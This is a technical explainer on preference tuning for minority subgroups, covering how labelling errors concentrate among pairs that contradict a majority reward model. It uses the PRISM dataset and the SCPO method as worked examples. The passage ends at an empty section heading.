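# Overfitting when preference tuning targets a minority subgroup that disagrees with the majority

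## Training a model for a subgroup that disagrees with the majority

Preference tuning is the stage of training in which a language model learns from people's choices between responses. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which an annotator marked as preferred. Developers normally pool the pairs from all annotators. Tuning for a subgroup means training on pairs from a minority population, such as the participants from one country, so that the model serves that population's preferences. An ordinary model already serves the subgroup where it agrees with the majority, so subgroup tuning matters mainly for the pairs on which it disagrees. Those pairs are fewer, and labelling errors make up a larger share of them. A model can overfit to them by learning the errors or by simply learning to reverse the majority's choices, and in either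 case it fails to learn what the subgroup wants.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a method called SCPO, gives an example of such a disagreement in an appendix. A participant from South Africa asked a chatbot how many countries use the death penalty. One response said 53 countries as of 2021 and credited Amnesty. The other began by explaining that a precise number is difficult to provide. The participant scored the first response 85 out of 100 and the second 30. A reward model, a network that gives each response a single score for quality, scored the first −0.06 and the second 1.02. This reward model had been trained on broad preference data, with no special attention to South Africans.

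This single pair is not enough to determine what a model should learn. South Africans in general may like a direct figure more than other people do, or it may be just this participant. Most people anywhere might also have chosen the figure, in which case the reward model overrates hedging. Or the participant may have selected the wrong response by mistake. Each explanation calls for different training.

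### How PRISM turns ratings into pairs

The pair comes from PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected at the end of 2023 and described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, most of whom held live conversations with language models. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants wrote their own prompts, some on anything they liked, some on their values, and some on a subject that divides their community. Up to four models responded to the opening prompt, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface stored the slider position as a number from 1 to 100 without showing participants the number. The top-rated model then continued the conversation alone, giving two responses per turn, which were more alike than the opening ones.

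Researchers turn scores into pairs by labeling the higher-scoring response as chosen and the other as rejected. Four responses can yield six pairs, while a later turn yields only one. The labels don't record the size of the difference. Oh and colleagues list an example in which a Chilean participant gave scores of 94 and 93 to two answers about cheating in exams. This one-point difference on an unnumbered slider produces the same kind of label as 85 against 30. When Kirk and colleagues ranked models from their own data, they set a tie threshold of 5, which would have made the Chilean pair a tie.

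Because PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, a typical pair has a label from only one person. The national samples are small too. PRISM has 91 participants born in South Africa, 63 in Chile and 47 in Israel, compared with 338 in the United States and 292 in the United Kingdom. Oh et al. treat the US and UK participants as the majority, leave them out, and tune for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada.

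Kirk and colleagues found that, across PRISM participants generally, refusals lowered a response's score, and "As an AI" disclaimers lowered it less strongly. The hedge in the death-penalty pair is not quite a refusal, but this result lends some support to the idea that the South African's choice was an ordinary human one that the reward model got wrong.

### From scores to contradicting pairs

The Bradley-Terry model, a formula of 1952 for paired comparisons, converts two scores into a probability of choice. For a prompt *x*, responses *y*₁ and *y*₂ and a score function *r*,

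$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The reward model's predicted probability depends only on the difference between the scores. For the death-penalty pair, the difference is −0.06 − 1.02 = −1.08, so the model assigns the participant's actual choice a probability of σ(−1.08), or about 0.25.

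The majority model (SCPO's "global reward model") is a reward model trained on broad data and used as a stand-in for majority preference. A pair is contradicting if the subgroup's label opposes the majority model's ranking, and agreeing otherwise. The disagreement gap is the majority model's score for the response the subgroup rejected minus its score for the one the subgroup chose, which is 1.08 here. The gap is negative when the majority model agrees with the subgroup.

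These definitions concern disagreement with a particular reward model, which need not be disagreement with people. With a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project as the majority model, about 41% of SCPO's training pairs are contradicting, where chance would give 50%. With the larger Tülu 3 reward model, the share is about a third, according to the paper. It is hard to believe that South African or Chilean culture explains a share as high as 41%, or that it explains why the share changes with the reward model. The tables also omit the US and UK participants, who make up the majority, so readers can't check how often the majority model contradicts their preferences. Oh and colleagues say they do not assume the majority model is correct.

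### Reward-model training and DPO

Training a reward model means adjusting *r* until the recorded choices become probable. Write *y*₊ for the chosen response and *y*₋ for the rejected one. The loss, averaged over pairs, is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_+)-r(x,y_-)\big)\big].$$

On the death-penalty pair, the majority model starts with a probability of about 0.25 and a loss (the negative log of that probability) of about 1.37. If training raised the score difference from −1.08 to +1.08, the probability would rise to 0.75 and the loss would fall to 0.29. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of one minus the pair's current probability. At the start it is therefore 0.75 for this pair and 0.25 for an agreeing pair with a gap of the same size. SCPO starts subgroup training from the majority model, so the contradicting pairs are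 exactly the ones the model gets wrong on the first step, and they largely determine the early updates, whether or not their labels are right.

A reward model only scores text. To change what a language model writes, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the language model, now called the policy π, to earn a high score while staying near a fixed starting copy, the reference policy:

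$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The KL term measures how far the policy has drifted, and β sets the price of drifting. The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved that relation for *r*. The reward comes out as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and in a Bradley-Terry difference the second term cancels. The language model can therefore act as its own reward model and train directly on pairs. The loss for this method, DPO, is

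$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Suppose training raises the log-probability of the chosen response from −40 to −38 and lowers that of the rejected one from −35 to −38. The log-ratios are then +2 and −3, a difference of 5. With β = 0.1, a common default, the expression inside σ is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. This gives a probability of 0.62 and a loss of 0.47, compared with a loss of 0.69 before training.

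The expression inside σ is the margin, which measures how much more the trained model favours the chosen response over the rejected one. For a reward model, it is the difference between the two scores. In DPO, every margin starts at zero because the policy and reference policy are identical at that point, so contradicting and agreeing pairs start with equal weight in the gradient. The reference policy and the majority model are both fixed points of comparison, but only the reference policy appears in the DPO loss. It is a language model that DPO keeps the trained model close to, while the majority model is used to supply scores.

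### Why pooled training follows the majority

Suppose 100 people label the same pair of responses, and 90 choose A while 10 choose B. If *p* is the reward model's probability for A, the total loss is −90 log *p* − 10 log(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = 0.9. That corresponds to a score difference of ln 9, about 2.2. The fitted reward model still reflects the size of the minority, because it gives B a probability of 0.1. But it scores A above B for everyone, and policy training then magnifies the difference. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the best policy at β = 0.1 favors A by odds of 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to one, so the ten people who chose B will almost never see it.

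DPO has the same optimum, so cutting out the reward model does not help. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that DPO replaces an explicit reward with an implicit one, "not with a theory of whose preferences count". *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that, with more than two responses, the best Bradley-Terry fit ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each rival it beats on each ballot. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) gives a proof that a single reward cannot align a model with groups whose preferences differ enough.

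Real datasets rarely contain 100 labels on one pair. PRISM has clusters of near-identical prompts at best, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked, and Kirk and colleagues report that people's preferences still differed within such clusters. In practice the majority wins through frequency: it supplies more pairs, and those pairs dominate the gradient. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on PRISM and compared margins by education level. The groups with few participants tended to have smaller margins than the average, and the average hid it. (Their margin is the raw difference in log-probability, without the reference policy.)

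The 0.9 could also come from label noise. The flip rate, ε, is the probability that a recorded label is the reverse of the annotator's real preference. If all 100 people prefer A and ε = 0.1, the expected count is again 90 to 10, so the model fits the same number as it would if 10 people really preferred B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a stronger result: when there are different kinds of annotators, pairwise choices alone cannot identify the distribution of their preferences, and rankings of three or more responses are necessary. PRISM's opening turns contain such rankings, but splitting them into unlinked pairs discards that information.

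### Overfitting in preference data

A model overfits when its fit to the training pairs keeps improving while its accuracy on new pairs from the same people stalls or falls. Preference tuning is prone to this because a pair with only one label looks unanimous. The loss −log σ(margin) falls from 0.13 at a margin of 2 to 0.007 at a margin of 5, and no finite margin minimizes it. In DPO, the tie to the reference policy, weighted by β, is meant to limit how far the model goes. *Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* (2024), following earlier work by Azar and colleagues, argues that this fails when one response always wins, because the optimum then drives the rejected response towards zero probability whatever the value of β. It also argues that a finite dataset can have much the same effect when the underlying preference is less absolute.

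A mistaken label contributes to the loss in the same way as a correct one. The damage depends on the error share, which is the fraction of pairs in a given set that are mislabeled. This share can be far higher among contradicting pairs than in the data as a whole.

### Three aims for the same ten labels

Whether the ten labels for B are a nuisance or the whole point depends on what the developer is trying to build.

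One aim is to suppress the minority's labels as noise. If 10 of 100 labels prefer B and are removed, the other 90 are unanimous and the fitted probability of A climbs towards 1. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, found that removing suspect labels works better than flipping them, and that a smaller clean dataset can beat a larger noisy one. It acknowledges that there is no ground truth for whether a preference label is correct, so it ranks cleaning methods by the quality of the resulting models. If quality is judged by majority taste, deleting the minority's labels will count as an improvement. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) takes the opposing view and cites evidence that annotator disagreement reflects real diversity. The same dataset can contain both noise and real disagreement,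 which makes the labels hard to judge.

A developer may instead want one model that serves the worst-off subgroup acceptably. Minimizing the larger of the two groups' average losses, −log *p* and −log(1 − *p*), gives *p* = 0.5, so the model favors neither group's preference, even if one group has ninety people and the other has ten. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this problem by adding the group's identity to the prompt, so that one model can answer the groups differently. However, *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) shows that when *MaxMin-RLHF* was used to train for the worst-off group, responses served the minority less well as its share of the data shrank.

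The remaining aim is to train a separate model for the subgroup, which makes overfitting to contradicting pairs most severe. Training on the ten labels alone pushes the model's probability of A towards zero, because none of those labels favours A. One wrong label among ten changes the best-fitting probability by 0.1, compared with 0.01 for one among 100. If the developer also discards the pairs on which the subgroup and the majority agree, the model has no examples of that agreement and can fit every remaining training pair by reversing the majority model's preferences.

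SCPO is a method of this kind that also does some noise suppression. It keeps a pair for training only if the majority model's probability for the subgroup's choice is below a filter threshold, τ. Setting τ = 0.5 keeps exactly the contradicting pairs, including the death-penalty pair, at 0.25. SCPO then gives each pair a weight that shrinks as the disagreement gap grows, and shrinks more slowly when the weighting temperature, *T*, is higher. A contradicting pair with gap *g* gets the weight $e^{-g/T}$, so the death-penalty pair counts for 0.34 at *T* = 1 and for 0.58 at *T* = 2. (SCPO's symbol for this temperature is β, which is unrelated to the β in DPO.) Down-weighting reduces the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted pairs that would carry as much information. It equals the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 100 pairs of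 which half have weight 1 and half 0.1, it is 55² / 50.5, or about 60.

One can test whether such a model has learned anything by scoring it on all held-out pairs from the subgroup (the full subgroup test) or only on the held-out contradicting pairs (the contradicting test, SCPO's "true country-specific" subset). A model that only reversed the OpenAssistant majority model's choices would score 100% on the contradicting test and about 41% on the full subgroup test.

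## Telling a real minority preference from a labelling error

As with the death-penalty pair, a label that contradicts the majority model can have four explanations: the subgroup shares the preference, the preference is one person's own, the label is a mistake, or the majority model is wrong about everyone. Subgroup tuning is meant to learn only the shared preference, but all four cases produce the same kind of label.

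One pair that Oh and colleagues print looks like a failure of the majority model. A Canadian asked how to start learning Japanese and whether it was too late at their age. One response thanked the participant for asking and explained that many people find Japanese easier than some other languages. The other began "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language", as though the chatbot were the one asking. The OpenAssistant reward model scored the answer −1.5 and the echo 4.75, which gives the participant's choice a probability of about 0.002. There is nothing distinctively Canadian about preferring an answer to an echo of the question. (The participant thought little of either, and scored them 31 and 11.)

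Another Canadian asked whether Nietzsche was wrong, and gave 92 to a response that opened with "As an AI language model, I cannot judge" and 52 to one that discussed the debate over his work. PRISM participants in general gave lower scores to responses with such disclaimers, so this may be one person's taste. The Chilean participant who gave 94 and 93 to the two responses about cheating in exams might well choose the other response on another day.

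Oh and colleagues acknowledge that some strongly divergent labels may be annotator errors, but their introduction describes the contradicting pairs as "genuinely distinctive cultural preferences".

### The missing comparison with US and UK participants

Oh and colleagues leave out PRISM's 630 US and UK participants, whose data could show how much of the 41% contradiction rate is due to nationality. The check requires no training, only scoring these participants' pairs with the majority model and counting how often it contradicts their choices.

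If it contradicts 40% of the US and UK labels, national differences could account for only one percentage point of the 41% for the other seven countries. If it contradicts 25%, they could account for sixteen points. The 41% has no baseline without this comparison, but the comparison would have flaws. Participants wrote their own prompts, so people in different countries asked about different things, and two groups can have the same contradiction rate while objecting to different things.

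The published results suggest that the baseline contradiction rate is high. This rate is 100% minus the untuned majority model's accuracy on held-out pairs from each country. For the OpenAssistant model, it is 36% in South Africa, 37% in Israel, 40% in Canada and Australia, 43% in New Zealand, 45% in Chile and 48% in Mexico. South Africa and Israel have lower rates than Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which is not what one would expect if contradictions measured distance from American and British taste. With Tülu 3 as the majority model, Canada has the lowest rate, at 31%, and Chile's falls from 45% to 36%.

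The held-out pairs come from about 15% of each country's participants, or roughly seven people for Israel, so the order of the countries is weak evidence. The fall in Chile is better evidence, because the people and their labels stay the same and only the reward model changes.

### How errors collect among contradicting pairs

Let *a* be the fraction of pairs on which the subgroup's real preference matches the majority's, with the majority model's ranking standing in for the latter. A label can contradict that ranking in two ways. The annotator really agrees with the majority and the label is a flip, which happens on a fraction *aε* of pairs, or the annotator really disagrees and the label is correct, which happens on a fraction (1 − *a*)(1 − *ε*). The error share among contradicting pairs is therefore

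$$\text{error share} = \frac{a\varepsilon}{a\varepsilon + (1-a)(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

In a set of 1,000 pairs with *a* = 0.8 and *ε* = 0.25, the annotators truly agree with the majority on 800 pairs, but labelling errors make 200 of these look like disagreement. They truly disagree on the other 200, but errors make 50 of these look like agreement. The labels therefore contradict the majority on 350 pairs, and 200 of those labels (57%) are errors. Of the 650 labels that match the majority, only 8% are errors. A developer who keeps only the contradicting pairs raises the error share of the training data from 25% to 57%.

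More accurate annotators do not necessarily help. With *a* = 0.9 and *ε* = 0.2, 260 pairs contradict the majority, and 180 of them (69%) are errors. Errors outnumber real disagreements whenever the error rate, *ε*, is higher than the rate of real disagreement, 1 − *a*.

The formula assumes that flips are equally likely on every pair, but people probably make more of them on close pairs. If the subgroup's real disagreements are mostly about close pairs, more of those disagreements get recorded as agreement, and errors make up an even larger share of the pairs that contradict the majority.

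A correct label that contradicts the majority model does not always reflect a subgroup preference, because the model may be wrong about everyone. If that explains half of the 150 real disagreements in the example, only 75 of the 350 contradicting pairs remain, or 21%. Some of these still reflect individual tastes rather than preferences the subgroup shares.

### One disagreement rate, many explanations

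A developer can observe how often labels contradict the majority model, but not *a* or *ε*. Calling the observed rate *c*,

$$c = a\varepsilon + (1-a)(1-\varepsilon), \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{1-\varepsilon-c}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

This is one equation with two unknowns. For every flip rate from zero up to *c* there is a value of *a* that fits the data perfectly. For SCPO's 41%:

| Flip rate *ε* | Real agreement *a* | Error share among contradicting pairs |
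|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0% |
| 0.20 | 0.65 | 32% |
| 0.25 | 0.68 | 41% |
| 0.35 | 0.80 | 68% |
| 0.41 | 1.00 | 100% |

The table ranges from a top row where the subgroup differs from the majority model on two pairs in five and makes no labelling errors, to a bottom row where it never differs. Collecting more pairs of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of *c* but would not show which row is correct.

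A second majority model narrows the range a little. Rearranging the equation gives *c* = *ε* + (1 − *a*)(1 − 2*ε*). The last term is not negative if annotators do better than chance, so the flip rate *ε* cannot exceed the contradiction rate *c* of any reward model that was not trained on these labels. Tülu 3 contradicts about a third of SCPO's training pairs and 37% of the held-out ones, which excludes the bottom row and puts a flip rate of 0.35 close to the limit.

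Improving the majority model leaves fewer pairs whose labels it contradicts, but a larger share of those pairs are labelling errors. A better model removes contradictions caused by its own mistakes, but not those caused by annotators' mistakes. By the same arithmetic, if *ε* = 0.25, replacing a model that contradicts 41% of labels with one that contradicts a third of them raises the share of labelling errors among the contradicting pairs from 41% to about 62%.

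### Asking the same person again

Repeated labels make it possible to estimate the error rate separately from the preference. If a person labels the same pair twice and each label independently has probability *ε* of being flipped, the two labels differ with probability 2*ε*(1 − *ε*), regardless of what the person or the majority prefers.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like chatbot responses that draw on their personal information. Ten crowdworkers came back after three days and judged the same pairs of responses again without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Setting 2*ε*(1 − *ε*) = 0.32 gives a flip rate *ε* of 0.2. This is probably an upper bound, because a participant who answered "about the same" the second time seems to count as having changed sides. Participants repeated 74% of the choices they had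 first marked "much better" and 59% of those marked "slightly better", which correspond to flip rates of about 0.15 and 0.29. The researchers dropped the "slightly better" labels from the data they used for modelling.

At a flip rate of *ε* = 0.2, about a third of SCPO's contradicting pairs would be errors. But this estimate of *ε* is imprecise because it rests on only 75 comparisons. The 95% interval for the repeat rate runs from about 57% to 79%, which implies a flip rate between 0.12 and 0.31 and an error share between 18% and 56%. The true uncertainty is wider because only ten people made the comparisons. They also compared different material from PRISM's, on a five-point scale.

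Having the same person label a pair more than once also helps distinguish a real preference from an error. In the example with *a* = 0.8 and *ε* = 0.25, a single label that contradicts the majority model is an error 57% of the time. If the person contradicts the model twice on the same pair, the chance that both labels are errors is 31%. If they contradict it three times, the chance that all three are errors is 13%.

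If a person makes the same choice when asked again, the first label was not a slip. Finding out whether the subgroup shares the preference requires asking other members about the same pair, and finding out whether the majority model is wrong requires asking members of the majority. The table shows the answers to expect, ignoring noise, after one person's label contradicts the majority model.

| Origin of the label | Same person, asked again | Others in the subgroup | People in the majority |
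|---|---|---|---|
| Shared subgroup preference | Same choice | Mostly the same choice | Mostly the opposite |
| One person's taste | Same choice | Mostly the opposite | Mostly the opposite |
| Annotation error | Opposite choice | Mostly the opposite | Mostly the opposite |
| Majority model wrong about everyone | Same choice | Mostly the same choice | Mostly the same choice |

### Labels with no preference behind them

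The flip model assumes that every annotator has a preference, which the label records correctly or incorrectly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, drawing on survey research that goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964, Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave answers with little relation to each other. Many seemed to have no opinion and to be answering out of politeness.

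Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotations into four types. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone with no preference, and they would exclude or down-weight it. A *constructed preference* is one the annotator forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the wording. It carries some information, and they recommend eliciting it more carefully. A *measurement artifact* comes from a failure of the task, as when someone does not read the response, and the remedy is a better task or better screening. A *genuine preference* is stable enough to train on, and they think methods for representing diverse values apply only to this type.

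One proposed way to tell a real preference from a labelling error is to check whether the annotator is consistent. Someone with a real preference should give similar answers when an item is repeated later, when the question is reworded, and when the two responses are swapped. They should also take compatible positions on items that involve the same value. But all of these checks can miss differences in how annotators interpret the question, which matters when comparing subgroups. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can be consistent. If participants in one country read the rating question differently from those elsewhere, they would pass every repetition test and appear to have different values. Detecting this requires interviews or statistical tests of whether an item works the same way in different populations.

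Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases in which one participant had rated near-identical prompts, and counted a score difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. Their main table gives 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (20%), but an appendix gives 24,138 out of 43,933 (55%) at the same similarity threshold, which contradicts the main table.

Neither figure is a flip rate. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical responses. In the other 70, the participant scored two different texts differently, as someone with a real preference would. The larger count probably has the same problem on a larger scale. PRISM's conversations yield at most about 48,000 response pairs, at up to six per opening prompt, and that is close to the larger count. Comparing different responses would also explain why the appendix finds almost the same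 rate, 54% to 55%, regardless of how similar the prompts are required to be.

The sounder evidence is a set of 44 cases in which scores differed by 15 to 90 points even though the prompt, response and model were the same. One participant gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps finding it balanced the first time and evasive the second. A response that only repeated the user's prompt got 47 and 1. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They counted all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, but none of the four involving contested values. Their coding rules nearly guarantee this result,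 because they assume that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting.

The 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent, so they cannot be used to estimate how often people are consistent. A changed score also does not necessarily reverse a label. For example, a response that falls from 87 to 54 still scores higher than an alternative at 30.

The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which had 100 people each rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts in it and judged three of the pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. On those three, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request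 for a plan to do much the same thing. On the other four pairs, one prompt seemed clearly worse, but 8% of the time people rated it more than 15 points less harmful than the other.

Here too, some of the inconsistency may reflect opinion. Raters gave the two reactor prompts average scores of 80 and 65, so as a group they thought one was worse, and a single researcher had judged the prompts equivalent. Two prompts about reverse-engineering an app are better evidence of unstable answers, because they averaged 48 and 49, yet 22% of individuals rated them more than 30 points apart.

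To test the effect of removing inconsistent raters, Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure of inconsistency. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme and divided the variance of each person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected in random sets of prompts rated by the same person. Raters above the median on this ratio gave harm scores 13 points lower on average than those below it. Removing the high-inconsistency raters flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, which is the paper's main result.

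The details in the appendix support a smaller number than 18.6%. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. Only adding the two counts gives a figure close to 18.6%, but removing the inconsistent raters accounts for just the 17.

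The measure may also label careful raters as inconsistent. Li and colleagues wrote their prompts to run from benign to plainly harmful, so a rater who scores a mild and a severe prompt on the same theme far apart has a high variance for a good reason. Whatever the reason for their variance, the raters labelled inconsistent were more permissive on average, so a filter that removes them removes part of a point of view along with the noise. A developer who applied such a filter to a subgroup could delete the disagreement that the tuning was meant to capture. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains an open question whether filtering or weighting by these diagnostics gives a better reward model.

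In PluriHarms, demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in how consistently people labelled. This is mildly reassuring, because the formula above would give misleading comparisons between groups if one group flipped its labels much more often than another. The listed predictors do not include nationality.

They take seriously the objection that a person who chooses A over B three times out of four has a weak preference for A, and that a model can reasonably learn it as a weak preference. They accept this for constructed preferences. It also means that a "flip" on a close pair may not be a mistake, which fits the lower repeat rate for "slightly better" choices. They reply that a noise model cannot distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a preference that depends on the wording.

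Repeating some items adds little to the cost of annotation. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items, at least 20 items apart. In their example of 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each, 5% repetition adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person for judging individual annotators, which is more than a PRISM participant could easily supply, but estimating a subgroup's average flip rate takes far fewer per person. If PRISM's 91 South Africans had each repeated three or four pairs, the roughly 300 repeats would have cost about $150 at that price. If they had given the same answer on 68% of those repeats, the estimated range for *ε* would have been roughly 0.16 to 0.25. At a contradiction rate of 41%, that range implies that about 25% to 41% of the contradictions were due to error.

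### Noise estimates that count disagreement as error

Few datasets include repeated labels, so researchers usually estimate the noise rate with a model. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels a trained classifier rates as unlikely, on five public datasets. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, scored the pairs in several datasets with an independent reward model and checked whether the chosen response scored higher. In four of the datasets, the chosen response scored higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs.

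| Dataset | Labels flagged by Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) | Pairs contradicting a reward model (Djuhera and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | 47.8% | – |
| HH-RLHF | 39.0% | – |
| UltraFeedback | 6.1% | 20–30% |
| HelpSteer | 3.6% | 20–30% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.4% | – |
| TuluDPO, ORPO | – | 20–30% |

For UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the two methods' estimates differ by a factor of at least three. The 48% for SHP is implausible as an error rate, since labels that are wrong half the time would carry no information. More likely, the classifier could not predict the labels. Pan and colleagues train on single responses rather than pairs, so their model may flag a mediocre response as mislabelled when it was correctly preferred to a worse one.

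The more serious problem for subgroup tuning is that these methods can count minority preferences as noise. Both measure disagreement between a label and a model, *c*, and report it as something like *ε*. If a tenth of a dataset came from people with consistent but unusual tastes, their labels would raise the estimate just as mistakes would. Djuhera and colleagues used their reward scores and ratings of prompt quality to build a smaller training set that did better on benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code. On such tasks, a label that contradicts a good reward model often is a mistake, but we can't infer from this result whether a South African prefers a direct answer.

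Some methods act on this reading. *wDPO* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines reversed labels as those that contradict the underlying reward signal. Its training method finds the pairs that the partly trained model most strongly contradicts and partly reverses them. In a pooled dataset, a small subgroup's most distinctive preferences are natural candidates for reversal. SCPO uses the same kind of measurement but treats a label that contradicts a reward model as revealing a culture. The disagreement alone doesn't show whether a label is an error or a real preference.

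### How much does the group predict?

Even if repeated labelling shows that a contradicting label was deliberate, the label could still reflect one person's taste rather than the subgroup's preference. This is more likely when people within the subgroup differ more from one another.

PluriHarms gives some idea of how well raters' traits predict their labels, because all 100 people rated the same prompts. Age, gender, education, politics, psychological measures and other traits explained 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations such as education with a caring outlook. Features of the prompts explained 27%. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation lies between prompts, which raters' traits can't explain, so it is fairer to compare the traits' share with the variation among people rating the same prompt. Even if that variation were only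 half of the total, traits and their combinations would explain about 14% of it, and the rest would be individual differences and noise. These figures are a rough guide, because they come from harm ratings rather than choices between responses and the traits don't include country, but they suggest that a single label reflects the individual rater more than the rater's group.

A real group difference can be hard to see in any one pair. If 60% of South Africans prefer the direct figure in the death-penalty pair, the labels of the other 40% are neither errors nor especially untypical. Only one of the 91 South Africans in PRISM labelled that pair. Even if all 91 had, the margin of error would be about ten points either way, so 60% could barely be distinguished from an even split.

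It is more practical to collect all the PRISM pairs in which a direct answer competes with a hedge, and compare how often South African participants choose the direct answer with how often US and UK participants do. This doesn't require a majority model, and individual mistakes tend to average out, but they also shrink the difference between the groups. If the real shares were 70% and 55%, flipping 20% of the labels at random would change the recorded shares to 62% and 53%. With one such pair per participant, a gap of that size could be due to chance.

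## Setting aside subgroup test data and reading the scores

Held-out pairs contain labelling errors just as training pairs do, so even a model that has learned the subgroup's preferences perfectly will score below 100% on the test. Before interpreting a score, a developer has to decide whose pairs to hold out and work out what a good model would score on them.

### Splitting by person

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that PRISM's median participant had six conversations. All of a participant's pairs reflect the same tastes, favourite subjects and habits with the slider. If a developer randomly assigns pairs to training and test sets, most participants end up in both, and a model can score well by learning about those individuals.

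Randomly assigning pairs to the training and test sets also leaks labels. The labels on all six pairs from an opening prompt come from the same four scores. If the training pairs rank response A above B and B above C, the label on a held-out pair of A and C follows. Keeping each conversation within one set prevents this, but the participant's other conversations may still be in the other set. Splitting by person is safer because no annotator then appears in both sets.

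In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of train-test split matters. They trained Llama 3 8B, with the kind of output layer that reward models use, to predict how individual people rated texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. Their five datasets contain 147,297 ratings from 2,614 annotators. When the test texts were new but the annotators had also appeared in training, telling the model each annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions on all five datasets. The same information made almost no difference when the test annotators were new.

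The improvement in the first version came mostly from annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the test set, with no consistent gain for people with common combinations. The model had apparently used the traits to identify individuals and had learned little about how the traits relate to ratings. Similarly, a reward model tuned on 40 Israelis and tested on other pairs from the same 40 could appear to have learned Israeli preferences when it had mostly learned to identify those individuals. The annotators were all American and rated single texts, so the experiment is not direct evidence about countries or preference pairs.

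The effect of a bad split can be small. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) trained a classifier to detect anxiety in posts and found that allowing posts by the same person in both the training and test data raised its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by only about 0.7 points. But an error of that size would matter in subgroup tuning, where the gains are also small. The tuned version of SCPO beats ordinary fine-tuning by 1.3 points on average.

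Some projects have good reason to include the same people in both the training and test sets. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) studies models that predict the labels of particular annotators, and its split ensures that every annotator has at least one label in the training set. That suits a product that will keep serving the same users, but a subgroup model is meant for members of the subgroup who never labelled anything.

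*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends making the split with a stable hash, a function that always turns the same identifier into the same number. A developer can hash each participant's ID and hold out the people whose numbers fall in the lowest 15% of the range. When more participants join, the earlier ones stay in the same set, whereas a seeded random shuffle can silently move people from the test set to the training set.

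### Keeping a validation set

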